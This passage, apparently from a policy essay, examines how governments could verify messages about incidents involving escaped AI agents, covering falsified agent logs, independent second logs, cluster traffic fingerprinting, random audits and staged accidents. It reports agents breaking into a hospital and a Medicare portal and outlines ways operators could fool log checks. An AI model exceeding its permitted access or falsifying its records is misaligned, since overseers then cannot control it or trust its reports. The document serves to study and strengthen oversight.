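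A bigger limitation is that the log may have been false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent falsify its record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The fingerprints still passed the check in all 28. Records can also be incomplete without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used program that the researchers had not altered, saved records with missing actions in 19 of 28 runs.

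Zhao proves that better seals cannot show whether a log is complete. Suppose a log lists two permitted actions. The agent may have done nothing else, or it may also have done something forbidden that the company left out. The log, signatures and fingerprints are the same in both cases, so an examiner who has only these must reach the same verdict in both and would be wrong in one. To tell the cases apart, the examiner needs a record that the company does not write.

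Dai and colleagues tested such a record by keeping a second log outside the agent's software and comparing the two. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Without the second log, the best AI model spotted only about half of the alterations, excluding one that also flagged two in five clean records as altered. A majority of human readers spotted 37%. None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check.

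A second log would help a rival government only if someone else kept it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that keeps its own log. The hospital's log meets this condition, but only for what happened in the hospital. Records of what happened before the agent got there might have to come from a network provider or a cloud company, and B may not trust A's companies to keep them honestly.

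### What research on AI agreements adds

Most research on verifying AI agreements is about limits on training and using very large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers activities that use thousands of chips for months, while an escaped agent may need only a few chips. Many of the proposed methods would therefore be more useful for checking a yearly declaration than a message about an incident.

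Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements, even at short notice, given political will and some cooperation from the countries being checked. But most of the methods they surveyed need years of research first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly concludes that checks relying on chips, network devices and sensors need years of research. It finds that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are closest to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work.

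Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these for incidents. Suppose 20 people at a company know that a report to B was false, and each has a 2% chance of revealing it within a year. If they decide independently, there is a 33% chance that at least one will reveal it. The real figure could be much lower, because colleagues who fear the same boss do not decide independently. Still, when an incident is large, it is hard to limit knowledge of the false report to three people.

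Accounting for computing power adds less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses whether chip tracking and on-site inspection are technically feasible, but not the legal and sovereignty disputes that would probably give two rivals the most trouble. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current that an Nvidia chip draws to check what its operator says it is doing. Such measurements could support a claim that A had switched off a group of machines, but they could not show that no copy of the agent was running somewhere else.

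Secure chips might one day prove that a particular program wrote a log, which would make it harder to falsify entries while the agent was running. Inspectors at a data centre could copy the disks before anyone wiped them. Either would strengthen an account of how an escape began, but the chips are not ready and the inspectors would have to be invited in.

One recent design would suit incident messages well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that taps every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes fingerprints of all the traffic and passes only these to a foreign inspector, while the operator stores the originals. Optical splitters let the operator confirm that the inspector receives nothing else. The inspector can later demand the original behind any fingerprint, but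 that original goes to a secure facility rather than to the inspector.

This would provide a record independent of the company's own log. After the break-in, B could name the hour, and a program in the facility could search the originals for the hospital's addresses. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Someone would also have to watch the building for unmonitored cables.

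If an operator misreports one record in 1,000, an inspector who checks 3,200 records at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch habitual misreporting, but to find one escaped agent, the inspector needs to know where to look. An incident message can provide that information.

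### How much checking is enough?

B can check a message after acting on it. In the earlier model, A has no incentive to lie if the chance of exposure, *q*, times the loss on exposure, *R*, exceeds the gain, *G*. Later checks raise *q*, and they affect what A says today if A knows about them in advance.

In the hospital case, *R* is 40, B thinks *G* could be anything from 0 to 20, and B holds back only if it is more than 75% sure of an accident. Suppose a lie has a 10% chance of being discovered without any checks, and the two governments then agree to review some incidents jointly. B picks the incidents at random after it receives the report, and each review exposes a false account 80% of the time.

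| Incidents reviewed | Chance of exposure (*q*) | Attackers that lie | B's belief in an accident when the message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% | 63% |
| One in four | 28% | 44% | Just over 75% |
| One in two | 46% | 8% | 94% |

B retaliates if no incidents are reviewed, barely holds back if one in four is, and holds back by a comfortable margin if one in two is. It makes this choice before anyone has looked at a log. A keeps its records closed in the other three quarters or half of cases, which eases the trade-off between checking and secrecy. Coe and Vaynman likewise find that monitoring never has to be perfect if it reveals nothing else of military value, because a state that complies is better off than without a deal.

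If A can refuse a review without penalty, an attacker will refuse and *q* falls back to 10%. But treating every refusal as a confession would repeat the mistake American officials made over Iraq. A sensible compromise would be to let A refuse one method if it offers another, such as a neutral examiner or a search by a jointly approved program. Reviews also do little to deter an attacker that stands to gain more than it could lose.

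### Staged accidents, slow checks and rented servers

An attacker could write a false log in advance and publish its fingerprint on time. This is harder than inventing an excuse afterwards, because the attacker must guess what the hospital will later find in its own records. A subtler attacker would loosen the controls on a test, let its agents drift towards the hospital and then hand over a complete and genuine log of the "accident". Comparing logs would not catch this, and Zhao accepts that even full records do not show what a person intended.

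B can at least count how many accidents hit sensitive systems, although the count won't help it judge the first one. Suppose hospitals, power grids and military networks make up 2% of the systems that stray agents could reach. If accidents strike at random, the chance that three in a row all hit such systems is one in 125,000. Real accidents are not that random, since agents with the same flaw may favour the same targets, but a government with several convenient accidents would still need to explain them.

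Some checks may also be too slow for a crisis. METR and Redwood needed six days with OpenAI's logs, and a hospital may need an answer in less than six hours. Other checks are faster. B can test a signature in seconds and a prepared log entry in minutes, and its engineers can search the hospital's records within hours. Even a review after the crisis can help, because the prospect of it gives A a reason to be truthful when it writes the message.

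B can also respond in steps. For unclear findings, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists requests for clarification, focused investigations, narrow use of more intrusive checks, temporary pauses and partial penalties. Disconnecting the hospital's network from the internet, for example, protects patients' data whatever the cause, without retaliating. Responding in steps fails if B's leaders believe a larger attack will follow within the hour.

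Agents are also difficult to trace to their operator, because they may work from rented servers, use stolen accounts or run on a model that anyone can download. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway records an email from the agent's account that is missing from the agent's log. The auditor cannot tell who sent the email, because other people may have used the account.

An incident message avoids some of this difficulty because A is claiming the agents as its own and can support the claim with details an outsider would be unlikely to know. To stop either side from copying the other, B would first send a fingerprint of the hospital's log, then A would reveal its own entries, and finally B would reveal the log. If the times and file names match, A almost certainly has the records of whoever ran the agents, and B has not doctored its evidence to fit A's story.

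A denial is much harder to support, because a company's own log cannot prove that its agents were never there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a host government's failure to report a violation could be a sign of complicity, because it should notice trouble on its territory before foreigners do. That inference seems too harsh for escaped agents. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that one of its own agents had broken into the Medicare portal, and the US government could hardly have known sooner. Until outside records cover the traffic leaving A's data centres, A's best answer to an accusation may be to help B trace the rented servers.
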